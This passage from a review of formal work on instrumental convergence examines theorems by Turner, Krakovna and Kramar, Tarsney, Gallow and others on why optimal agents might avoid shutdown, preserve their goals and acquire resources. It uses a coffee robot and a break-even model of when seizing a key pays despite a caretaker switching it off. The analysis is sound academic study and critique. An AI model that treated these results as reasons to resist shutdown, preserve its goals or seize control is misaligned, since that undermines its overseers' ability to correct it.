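These results hold at every discount rate, but they require the futures to match step by step. The coffee robot's futures don't, because it can be off after one step but needs two to reach the kitchen. For far-sighted agents, Turner and colleagues prove a version that compares only where the agent spends its time in the long run. It implies that, for any given resting place, most permutations make it best not to end up there if there are at least two others. A robot may still pass through such a place, for instance by pausing in the middle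 of a room, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other resting places within reach.

The best action doesn't always lead to more power. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a state with power 3/4 and a state with power 2/3. The more powerful state is the best next step for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others. The result about power therefore can't substitute for the result about optimal choice.

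These theorems assume an environment with finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and optimal behaviour. They also give every permutation of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others.

### Agents that do not optimise

Real systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$ as input. This could be a utility function, or the reward settings that someone uses in training. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if permuting the parameter can change its choice from $A$ to $B$. More exactly, it is retargetable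 $n$ times over if there are $n$ permutations such that:

- each turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$;
- the new setting is one the procedure could actually have; and
- no two of the new settings coincide.

Every setting that favours $A$ then brings with it at least $n$ settings of its own that favour $B$. Among the permutations of any $\theta$,

$$\#\{\text{settings favouring } B\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\text{settings favouring } A\}$$

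If there are no ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings favour $B$. For the coffee robot, $A$ is being off and $B$ contains the two rooms, so $n$ is 2 and the share is 2/3 again.

Their main illustration is a simplified Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser survives in four of them, as does a minimiser, which picks the worst outcome. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, which here means worth at least 3. It is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

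Averaged over the six cases, each of these procedures survives with probability 2/3. So does a procedure that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, because the probability depends only on how many of the outcomes involve survival. Seeing Pac-Man avoid the ghost therefore tells an observer who knows nothing about the utilities nothing about which of these procedures Pac-Man is using. Avoiding the ghost may still show some competence. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random, and a Pac-Man that moved at random might not escape.

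The theorem doesn't hold for procedures that can't be redirected, such as one that always chooses the ghost. Another example is DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, when it plays Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever reward the designers attach to the items elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, finds its way through the game, so changing the rewards can probably change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. This is plausible, since people want methods that can train a system for many tasks, but the paper's argument about trained systems is partly informal.

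The theorem's prediction also depends on whether the parameter changes the rewards for actions or for later outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the rewards are attached to actions, most parameter settings lead the player to choose one of the four fatal actions. If they are attached to later outcomes, most settings lead it down the ladder. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore requires knowing what the system's objective assigns value to.

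### Objectives that fit the training

A count of all permutations ignores that training is supposed to favour some objectives over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

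Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Training never covered this state or anything reachable from it, so an objective that is compatible with the training stays compatible if the rewards of these unseen states are swapped. If a compatible objective favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting produces a compatible objective that favours carrying on. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible objectives lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

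They list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent is sufficiently far-sighted.
- No state from training is reachable from the new state.

The rule about negative rewards matters because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, when the agent visits that state, whereas Turner and colleagues let the agent collect it at every step. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, shutdown gives a reward of 1, and another state gives 0.1 per step. Counting from the next step, the discounted total is 0.99 for shutdown and 9.9 for staying in the other state. The agent therefore carries on, even though the reward for shutdown is ten times the other state's reward per step. If both rewards are negative instead, the totals are −0.99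 and −9.9, so the agent shuts down. An objective that penalises every minute a job takes could have this effect.

The result also requires that shutdown never came up in training. If it did, the reward for shutdown can no longer be swapped, and the proof fails. The theorem assumes that the agent has learned a goal, so it cannot be evidence that trained systems have goals.

### When no option opens others

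The theorems predict no tendency in environments where every choice leaves the same number of options open. Suppose an agent only writes three letters, each *a* or *b*, and its objective can give any value to any finished string. Four of the eight possible strings begin with *a* and four with *b*, so each first letter is best for half of the objectives. If writing *b* first ended the session, it would lead to only one string, and *a* would be best with probability 4/5.

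The balance would remain if the letters appeared on a screen in a busy office, as long as nobody there could stop the agent from writing. A particular objective, such as getting readers to send money, might well favour strings that manipulate people. But for every objective that favours one string, another favours a different string just as strongly, so objectives as a whole do not tend to favour any string over the others.

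This environment exposes a weakness in the method, because an analyst can make other environments look like it. Suppose the coffee robot's building logs every command the robot's program issues. After shutdown the motors are dead, but the program keeps issuing commands and the building keeps logging them. If the program chooses between two commands at each of ten later steps, shutdown and the corridor each lead to 1,024 possible logs. If objectives can give any value to any log, shutdown is best for half of the objectives, even though the log doesn't change what the robot can do in the building.

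The original 2/3 returns if we consider only objectives about where the robot ends up. That restriction is reasonable for a coffee robot, but it assumes something about what objectives are like. Tarsney argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence, which is meant to hold across a wide range of goals and environments.

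### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad makes three objections to using these theorems in arguments about AI catastrophe. The first is that the theorems show a tendency to avoid shutdown, not to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown mostly matters later in the argument, when someone suggests switching off power-seeking systems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

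Their definition doesn't help close the gap. An agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

The best reply is that the theorems also apply to obstacles other than shutdown. Suppose a guard lets the coffee robot into only one of five rooms, and removing the guard would open all five. If the robot is far-sighted and the rooms' rewards are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, removing the guard is better with probability 4/5 and makes no difference otherwise. The mathematics would be the same if a locked door blocked the robot instead of a guard.

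This reply works only if removing people leaves more futures open. The guard might be the only person who can unlock the other four rooms. Gallow similarly argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. We can't tell from the theorems which situation is more common. The theorems also leave out how much an agent would sacrifice to keep its options open, so Thorstad's objection succeeds against the inference to catastrophe. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that many objectives favour keeping control over one's own operation.

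### Dreamland

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. Each state there is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. For example, if the coffee robot can choose between two rooms and a Dreamland with 98 resting places, Dreamland has a 98 per cent chance of being best.

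Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. We therefore can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

A defender should accept the second option and change what gets counted. Few objectives that anyone would give a robot distinguish between 98 ways of counting sheep, but many distinguish between the kitchen and the office. Turner and Tadepalli give an example of this kind in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where reward depends only on which items the player is carrying, such as keys and swords. Adding a thousand empty rooms would create no new combinations of items, so it would give the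 player no new reason to go there.

This answers both Dreamland and the log of useless commands, but the defender now has to say in advance which differences an agent's objective is likely to depend on. The prediction that the agent will avoid shutdown is only as reliable as that judgement.

### What a permutation tells us about an agent

The last objection is that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. Thorstad imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each room on the left and 1 to each room on the right, so it will shut down. Most permutations of its values would make it do something else, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

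He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but it isn't luck that they aren't. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding these options greatly increases the number of permutations of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

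A modest preference in training can outweigh the number of objectives that favour a room. Suppose the robot can choose one of nine rooms or shutdown, and each of ten objectives favours a different option. If all ten objectives were equally likely, the probability that the robot chooses a room would be 90 per cent. If training makes the objective that favours shutdown 20 times as likely as each of the others, the probability that the robot shuts down is 20/29, or about 69 per cent.

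Krakovna and Kramar's theorem offers the best reply, because it concerns situations that training provides no direct evidence about, whereas Thorstad's upbringing presumably taught him a good deal about robbery. If nothing in training bears on shutdown, the agent's behaviour in training can't rule out an objective that would lead it to resist shutdown. But this shows only that such objectives are possible. To get a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects at random from the compatible objectives, and learning may not work that way. A person who has never had the chance to blackmail anyone still has views about blackmail, which follow from what they learned in other situations. How trained systems extend their objectives to new situations is an empirical question.

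Turner has become cautious about applying the results to trained systems. He and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained system will try to obtain reward. In 2023 he added a warning to his online explanation of the original theorems, calling the explanation correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a system that plans using an internal utility function. Anyone applying them this way would first need evidence that the system has such a function and some idea of which outcomes it distinguishes.

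## Predicting control when the objective is unknown

The theorems about permuted rewards concern agents that collect reward as they move from state to state. An expected utility maximiser may instead care about a single result, such as who wins an election. Tarsney looks for predictions that hold whatever a maximiser values. There are some, but they cover fewer choices than the phrase "seeking power" suggests.

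### What a position makes possible

Tarsney describes a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite list of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each of its choices. Following a strategy gives each outcome some probability, and a lottery is a full set of these probabilities. From each position, the agent can bring about any lottery in some set, and a maximiser values the position by the best lottery in that set.

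An observer who doesn't know the agent's utility function can treat it as random. Tarsney gives "random" three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** swapping utilities between outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely, so no outcome has a head start.
- **Regularity:** every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- **Non-uniformity:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent has no real goals.

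Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread, because an observer who doesn't know the agent's objective has no reason to, so a prediction has to hold for every probability distribution that meets the three conditions. Suppose the agent chooses between two positions, and an observer ranks one above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random maximiser is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

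An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean at least four things:

| The more powerful position's lotteries... | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | Strict |
| surround the other's, so the agent could improve on any of them in any direction | Absolute |
| include the other's after a relabelling of outcomes, and more | Weak |
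| surround the other's after a relabelling of outcomes | Strict |

In the first case, the agent cannot do worse in the larger set, and under some utility functions one of the extra lotteries is the best. In the second case, the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

The prediction is weaker when one choice offers everything another does only after outcomes are relabelled. Suppose the lift leads to coffee with probability 1/2, tea with 1/3 and water with 1/6. The stairs offer a choice between two lotteries over coffee, tea and water, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of coffee and tea turns the lift's lottery into the first of these, so the stairs then offer everything the lift does and one more lottery. But water is equally likely in all three lotteries, so an agent takes the lift if it prefers coffee to tea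 and the stairs if it prefers tea. If those preferences are equally likely, the agent is no more likely to take the stairs than the lift.

Tarsney argues that survival and free information usually count as power in the first sense. An agent that stays alive can choose to do nothing, which may lead to the same lottery as being dead, and an agent with extra information can ignore it. Gallow warns that results like these can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same way. Tarsney replies that the results also bear on what an agent will risk. If one position's lotteries surround another's, every maximiser with non-uniform utilities will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach the first position. How large a chance it will accept depends on its utility function.

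### Two badges

The more serious limit is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose the coffee robot can take the left corridor to the kitchen or the office, or the right corridor to the laboratory or the storeroom. Neither set of outcomes includes the other, but they match after relabelling, so a random maximiser is equally likely to go either way. Counting outcomes works here, as it did for the permuted rewards, because the robot is certain to reach the room it picks.

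It stops working when the options only shift probabilities. Tarsney's proof uses an example of this kind, which is easy to follow with four rooms. The building assigns the robot to a room at random, but the robot can first pick up one of two badges:

- **The veto badge** lets it rule out one room. The other three then have probability 1/3 each.
- **The vote badge** lets it name a favourite. That room has probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

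An easy-to-please robot assigns a utility of 1 to three rooms and 0 to the fourth. A hard-to-please robot assigns 1 to one room and 0 to the other three.

| | Veto badge | Vote badge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The observer may have no idea which room is the odd one out, so symmetry holds in both rows. Regularity requires a little probability on every other kind of utility function, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. An observer who ranks the veto badge as more powerful will therefore be wrong about nearly all robots if most are hard to please. An observer who ranks the vote badge higher will be wrong if most are easy to please, and one who ranks the badges equally will be wrong in both cases. So no ranking of every possible position can be even weakly convergent.

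Tarsney considers a numerical score that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. Both badges score 31/48, so the score doesn't help predict which one the robot will choose. With four rooms, the veto badge is better exactly when the two middle utilities sum to more than the highest and lowest. To predict the choice, an observer must know something about the spread of the robot's utilities, though not which rooms it likes.

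### Near-absolute power

A third badge, the master badge, would let the robot choose its room outright. It would give the robot what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The master badge is worth 1 to both robots, and no utility function ranks either of the other badges above it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If the master badge gave the chosen room a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it would be worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please robot and 0.97 to the other.

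The risk of seeking control still matters. Suppose that trying for a perfect master badge carries a one-in-ten risk of an outcome worth 0, so that the attempt is worth 0.9 on average. The hard-to-please robot should try, since its best alternative is worth 1/2. The easy-to-please robot should take the veto badge, which guarantees it 1.

So instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power and poor prospects without it. Tarsney thinks it may predict little about agents with many strong rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

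An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each friend can therefore bring about any pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal.

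### Biases in random desires

Gallow instead imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every complete history of the world, including her own actions. An observer who doesn't know these numbers has the same expected value for each one, thinks that values above and below it are equally likely, and treats the numbers as independent of each other.

Tarsney's argument about survival no longer works under this finer description of outcomes. Being alive and idle is now a different history from being dead, so the histories open to Sia if she lives no longer include the one in which she dies, and she may prefer either of the two. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans. With three or more options, however, Gallow finds that some are more likely than others to be best.

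One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many histories, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, and averages tend to stay near the middle. An act with one certain result can be very good or very bad, so it is more likely to come first. Gallow proves this for numbers that follow a common bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that curve and $P_A(W)$ is the probability of history $W$ given act $A$, the expected utility of $A$ has standard deviation

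$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This equals $\sigma$ when the result is certain and $\sigma/2$ when four results are equally likely. In Gallow's example with three acts, their probabilities of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent each if the chances were equal. He also proves that each of $n$ acts has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ probability of being best, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

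Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires so that she is sure to choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two histories, and if she changes them, she gets a third. When the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3.

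The same reasoning favours options that lead to more choices later. Suppose a new prize appears each day for ten days, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Only one of the ten endings is taking the first prize, so if the prizes' values are equally distributed, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This holds whether she plans every choice in advance or predicts at each step what her later self will do.

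That is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with playing, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to stop.

He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. A bias only makes an act more likely than some alternatives. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either. The biases can also conflict. For example, a more capable Sia may have more choices but also a less predictable future.

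### Whole plans and first moves

A commenter on Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that its models included nothing like improving one's technology, which matters because of what it allows an agent to do afterwards. Gallow answered that his result covers any two plans, however long. Plans that gain power early are favoured because there are more of them, but disfavoured because they leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger.

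The commenter's next point does weaken Gallow's conclusion. One possible plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another improves technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires may be equally likely to favour either plan, while nearly all of the *best* plans start by improving technology. Predicting what Sia will do first requires knowing how the best plans start, and a result about pairs of whole plans doesn't settle that.

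Whether the best plans start that way depends on how an agent's desires for similar outcomes are related. Suppose the robot has two moves to shift a crate along a line. It can push the crate one metre left or right on each move, or spend the first move fetching a trolley and then push the crate ten metres left or right. Each first move leads to two complete plans. If the value of each plan is independent of the others, the probability that fetching the trolley is the best first move is only 1/3.

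Most people would expect a robot that wants the crate at 10 metres to rate 9 metres almost as highly. So suppose the robot wants the crate as close as possible to a target. Without the trolley, it can leave the crate at −2, 0 or 2 metres, and with the trolley, at −10 or 10. The trolley is better for any target more than 6 metres from the start. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 20 metres of the start, the trolley is better in 70 per cent of cases. If the target is always within 5 metres, the trolley never helps.

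Several commenters argued that similar worlds should have similar values, which Gallow's independence assumption rules out. He asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. One commenter suggested that the only non-arbitrary choice is the distribution that training produces, which no argument about goals in general can establish.

### More than enough

People who say that resources help with almost any goal often don't say what alternative they are comparing with having those resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. The obvious account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving it more likely, but this doesn't specify which alternative the action is being compared with.

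Promoting a goal can't mean making it more likely than if the agent did nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing would. Nor can promoting a goal mean making it more likely than if the agent didn't do the act in question. Suppose instead that an email to either the department's chair or the dean guarantees Artie the job, and that he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair promotes his goal, but it doesn't make the job more likely, because he would have got it anyway by writing to the dean.

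Sharadin solves this by naming the alternative to an action. Writing to the chair *rather than to the college president*, who would turn Artie down, promotes getting the job, while writing to the chair *rather than to the dean* does not. The claim about resources then splits in two. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has no option in between. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals give no such reason. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

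Philosophers have also proposed that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting a grain improves the fit, but owning a warehouse full of equipment doesn't, because it doesn't add to the number of grains counted. On this account, resources promote a goal only if they are part of what the goal is about.

An expected utility maximiser doesn't need either account, because it already compares each option with the others. But Sharadin's demand to name the alternative still applies to it. The stick-of-gum example is less reassuring for a maximiser than for a person. If one dollar gave a 99 per cent chance of getting the gum and a fortune gave 99.9 per cent, a maximiser that cared about nothing else would take the fortune if it were free. Bostrom's paperclip-maker likewise keeps recounting its 32 paperclips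 to make slightly more certain that it has met its goal.

Sharadin accepts that more resources might always be useful for an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of pi, but points out that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail more badly. Suppose moderate resources are certain to yield 100 digits, while an attempt to get extreme resources yields 1,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails. If the agent values each digit equally, it should try for extreme resources only if the chance of success is above one in ten.

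### Keeping the same goal

Gallow agrees with Bostrom about one item on his list, goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They understand instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail to take the means to any of its goals.

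A critic illustrates Southan and colleagues' argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops painting. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never instrumentally irrational.

The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because at that moment she wanted the wall to be blue and knew that this required keeping the goal. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They hold that keeping a goal is an exception among the means to achieving it, because an agent that gives up the goal never fails at a goal it still has.

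The disagreement depends on what Marian is trying to achieve. If she assigns a utility of 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other, pressing the button is better. If she wants only to avoid failing at goals she holds at the time, neither choice involves a failure and she has no reason to press it. A standard expected utility model assigns utilities to outcomes such as the colour of the wall, so a maximiser of this kind presses the button unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Southan allows for this in his replies to critics, where he writes that keeping a goal is usually useful and can be rational, and that his argument does not predict what an agent will do. The argument therefore shows that goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates its future, but agents that judge the future by their present utility function still have an incentive to preserve their goals.

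### Summaries that unlike goals share

All these results are about which positions give access to given outcomes. The alignment researcher John Wentworth instead starts from the physical world and asks which variables agents with different goals would want to control.

In his view, most details of a system have no predictable effect far away. A star's brightness and mass predictably affect its planets, but the motion of each swirl of plasma inside it does not. A computer program depends on whether a transistor is on or off, not on its exact voltage. The details do have effects, but these pass through many unmeasured variables, and not knowing even a few of those variables makes the effects look random.

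Let $X$ be the full state of a system and $f(X)$ the summary that matters at a distance. If a goal concerns only distant things, the expected utility of an action depends on $X$ only through $f(X)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid X, a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid f(X), a\,]$$

Here $a$ is what the agent does elsewhere. Once the agent controls the summary, it gains nothing more by controlling the remaining details. Agents with quite different distant goals should therefore compete for the same summaries.

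Wentworth applies this to resources by treating events in the distant future as far away. In the strategy game StarCraft, a player can move units and rebuild buildings, so their current positions matter little over a long game. What the player can do later depends mainly on how many resources are left. Likewise, whether a robot can deliver coffee or clean floors tomorrow depends on how much charge its battery holds tonight, not on which cells hold it. Two robots with those jobs would compete for a single charger.

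A goal about local detail can lead to different behavior. Suppose a robot's only objective is to hold one battery cell at exactly 3.70 volts for the next minute. It cares about a detail that the other robots ignore, and it may waste the rest of the charge to get it right. But if it must hold the cell at that voltage for a year, it will need power, spare parts and protection from people who want to replace the battery. Many of these resources would also be useful to the other robots. The exception is therefore fairly narrow and covers only goals that are both local and short-term.

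The proposal also depends on the world being orderly enough for a short summary to capture the details that affect far-off events. If those events depended on every detail, as the output of a cryptographic hash function depends on every bit of its input, no short summary would exist. Sometimes a tiny detail does matter far away, as with the digits of a bank password. Wentworth can include the digits in $f(X)$, but if enough such details belonged there, an observer would learn very little from the claim that agents compete for summaries. Agents may also care about the same variable but want different values of it, as when two people fight over a thermostat because one wants the room warmer and the other wants it cooler. Resources are a special case because having more of them usually gives an agent more options.

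### Information and power

Later formal work connects shared summaries to power through the information different agents would want. Suppose a robot can store only a little information about its surroundings before it acts. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible utility function exactly when garbling the first could produce the second. Few pairs of sources meet this condition, so with no limits on what agents value, agents with different goals share few preferences about information.

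Objectives share more if they all concern outcomes in a common world, where different combinations of circumstances and actions can lead to the same outcome. Suppose the robot is outside a building whose door code is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and there is a red or blue poster beside the door. The robot gets one attempt at the code and can store one bit. If it stores the code, it can reach any room for certain. If it stores the poster's colour, it gets in half the time. For any objective about where the robot ends up, storing the code is at least as good as storing the colour. Storing the colour is better if the objective is to report it correctly, for the same reason that voltage matters to the robot with the single battery cell.

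Whatever its objective about outcomes, an agent expects to do at least as well with one source of information as with another if the first lets it bring about every lottery that the second does. This general condition is the same as Tarsney's first sense of power. As before, if the lotteries available with the first source include a relabelled copy of those available with the second, the first gives at least as high an expected utility on average over any distribution of objectives that treats the relabelled outcomes alike.

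However, the most useful information for an agent to track can change with its memory capacity, even if its objective stays the same. In one artificial environment, an agent whose memory has four settings does best to track one feature of its surroundings, whatever its objective. An agent with five settings does best to track a different, unrelated feature.

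## When gaining control pays and when it does not

If an observer knows what a system is pursuing, there is no need to count objectives or guess at their distribution. What remains is to work out whether control is worth its price. Suppose that the coffee robot has a whole shift of deliveries to make, and that people often leave the kitchen door locked. Getting hold of a key makes sense only under certain conditions:

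- **Room for improvement:** the door isn't already open whenever the robot needs it.
- **Influence:** something the robot can do will get it the key.
- **Time:** enough of the shift remains for the robot to use the key.
- **Price:** the key brings in more than it costs to get.
- **Unmet demand:** further coffees still count for something.
- **Weak resistance:** nobody blocks or punishes the attempt so heavily that the gain disappears.

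Meeting one condition especially well can sometimes make up for falling short on another. For example, a long shift can justify using a lot of resources to gain control, but it can't make up for every kind of resistance.

### A break-even model

Let the shift have $T$ rounds. In each round the robot attempts one delivery, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or 0.9 if it has the key. Getting the key takes two rounds, in which the robot delivers nothing. It therefore expects $0.6T$ coffees without the key and $0.9(T-2)$ with it, so getting the key pays when

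$$0.9(T-2) > 0.6T, \quad\text{that is, when } T > 6.$$

At six rounds, both plans yield 3.6 coffees. At ten rounds, the key yields 7.2 against 6.

If the attempt also carries a 40 per cent risk of ending the shift, perhaps because the caretaker catches the robot and switches it off, going for the key yields only $0.6 \times 0.9(T-2) = 0.54(T-2)$. This is below $0.6T$ for every $T$. A longer shift doesn't help, because each extra round adds 0.6 coffees to the plan without the key and only 0.54 to the plan of going for it.

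In general, let $p$ be the success rate without control, $q$ the rate with it, $c$ the number of rounds it takes to get, and $r$ the risk that the attempt ends everything. Control pays when

$$(1-r)\,q\,(T-c) > pT.$$

If $(1-r)q$ is no greater than $p$, gaining control is not worthwhile, however long the horizon. With the robot's figures, this happens once the risk reaches one in three. At a risk of 30 per cent, just below that limit, the key is worth getting only in shifts of more than 42 rounds.

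The result also depends on what a failed attempt costs. Keep the 40 per cent chance of failure, but vary what follows it:

| After a failed attempt | Expected coffees | The attempt pays |
|---|---|---|
| The shift ends | 0.54(T − 2) | Never |
| People watch the robot, and its success rate drops to 0.3 | 0.66(T − 2) | When T is above 22 |
| The robot has lost two rounds and carries on at 0.6 | 0.78(T − 2) | From 9 rounds up |

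A caretaker can therefore deter the robot without catching it more often, by making failure more expensive.

All of this assumes that every coffee counts equally. Suppose instead that the robot needs only one successful delivery in ten rounds. Its chance of success without the key is $1 - 0.4^{10}$, or about 99.99 per cent. The key can raise that chance by only about one in 10,000, so the robot should not take it if the risk of ending the shift is any larger. A robot that counts every coffee would accept a risk of up to one in six over the same ten rounds. As with the stick of gum, a maximiser would still take a riskless key, but a small risk would be enough to deter it.

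### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to test the common reassurance that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. In the model, the world consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources determine which actions are possible, and the actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. Resources have no value of their own. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

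The proof uses a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. Any plan that leaves alone a region the agent doesn't care about can be changed to include a cheap lunch there that draws only on spare resources. This may change the region's state, but the agent is indifferent to that and the other regions lose nothing, so the new plan is at least as good as the old one. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than any plan that leaves the region alone could achieve, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

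An agent that cares a little about the region may still take resources from it. Suppose the best result elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 13 with them. If the region's own state can change the total value by at most 2, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region, because the gain of 3 is larger. If it can change the total by 4, the theorem doesn't settle whether every optimal plan does so.

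These theorems show that the agent takes something, but not how much. To study the amount, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world in which each region is a row of symbols. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into a permanent X and gaining a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It values 1s, with a different weight for each region. If one region has zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all of that region's symbols, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent turns symbols into 1s and burns what it can't use. In both cases, inhabitants who liked their original pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

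The theorems depend mostly on their assumptions about what the agent gives up to gain control. The agent acts in every region at once, so taking resources from one place doesn't delay it anywhere else. It can add steps to any plan, and only the final state counts, so the horizon is always long enough. It knows exactly what each action will do, so there is no risk. In the break-even model, this means $c$ and $r$ are both zero. Resistance is modelled only as the way a region responds to the agent's actions. If the inhabitants could make every intrusion use up more resources than it yields, there would be no cheap lunch and the theorems would not apply.

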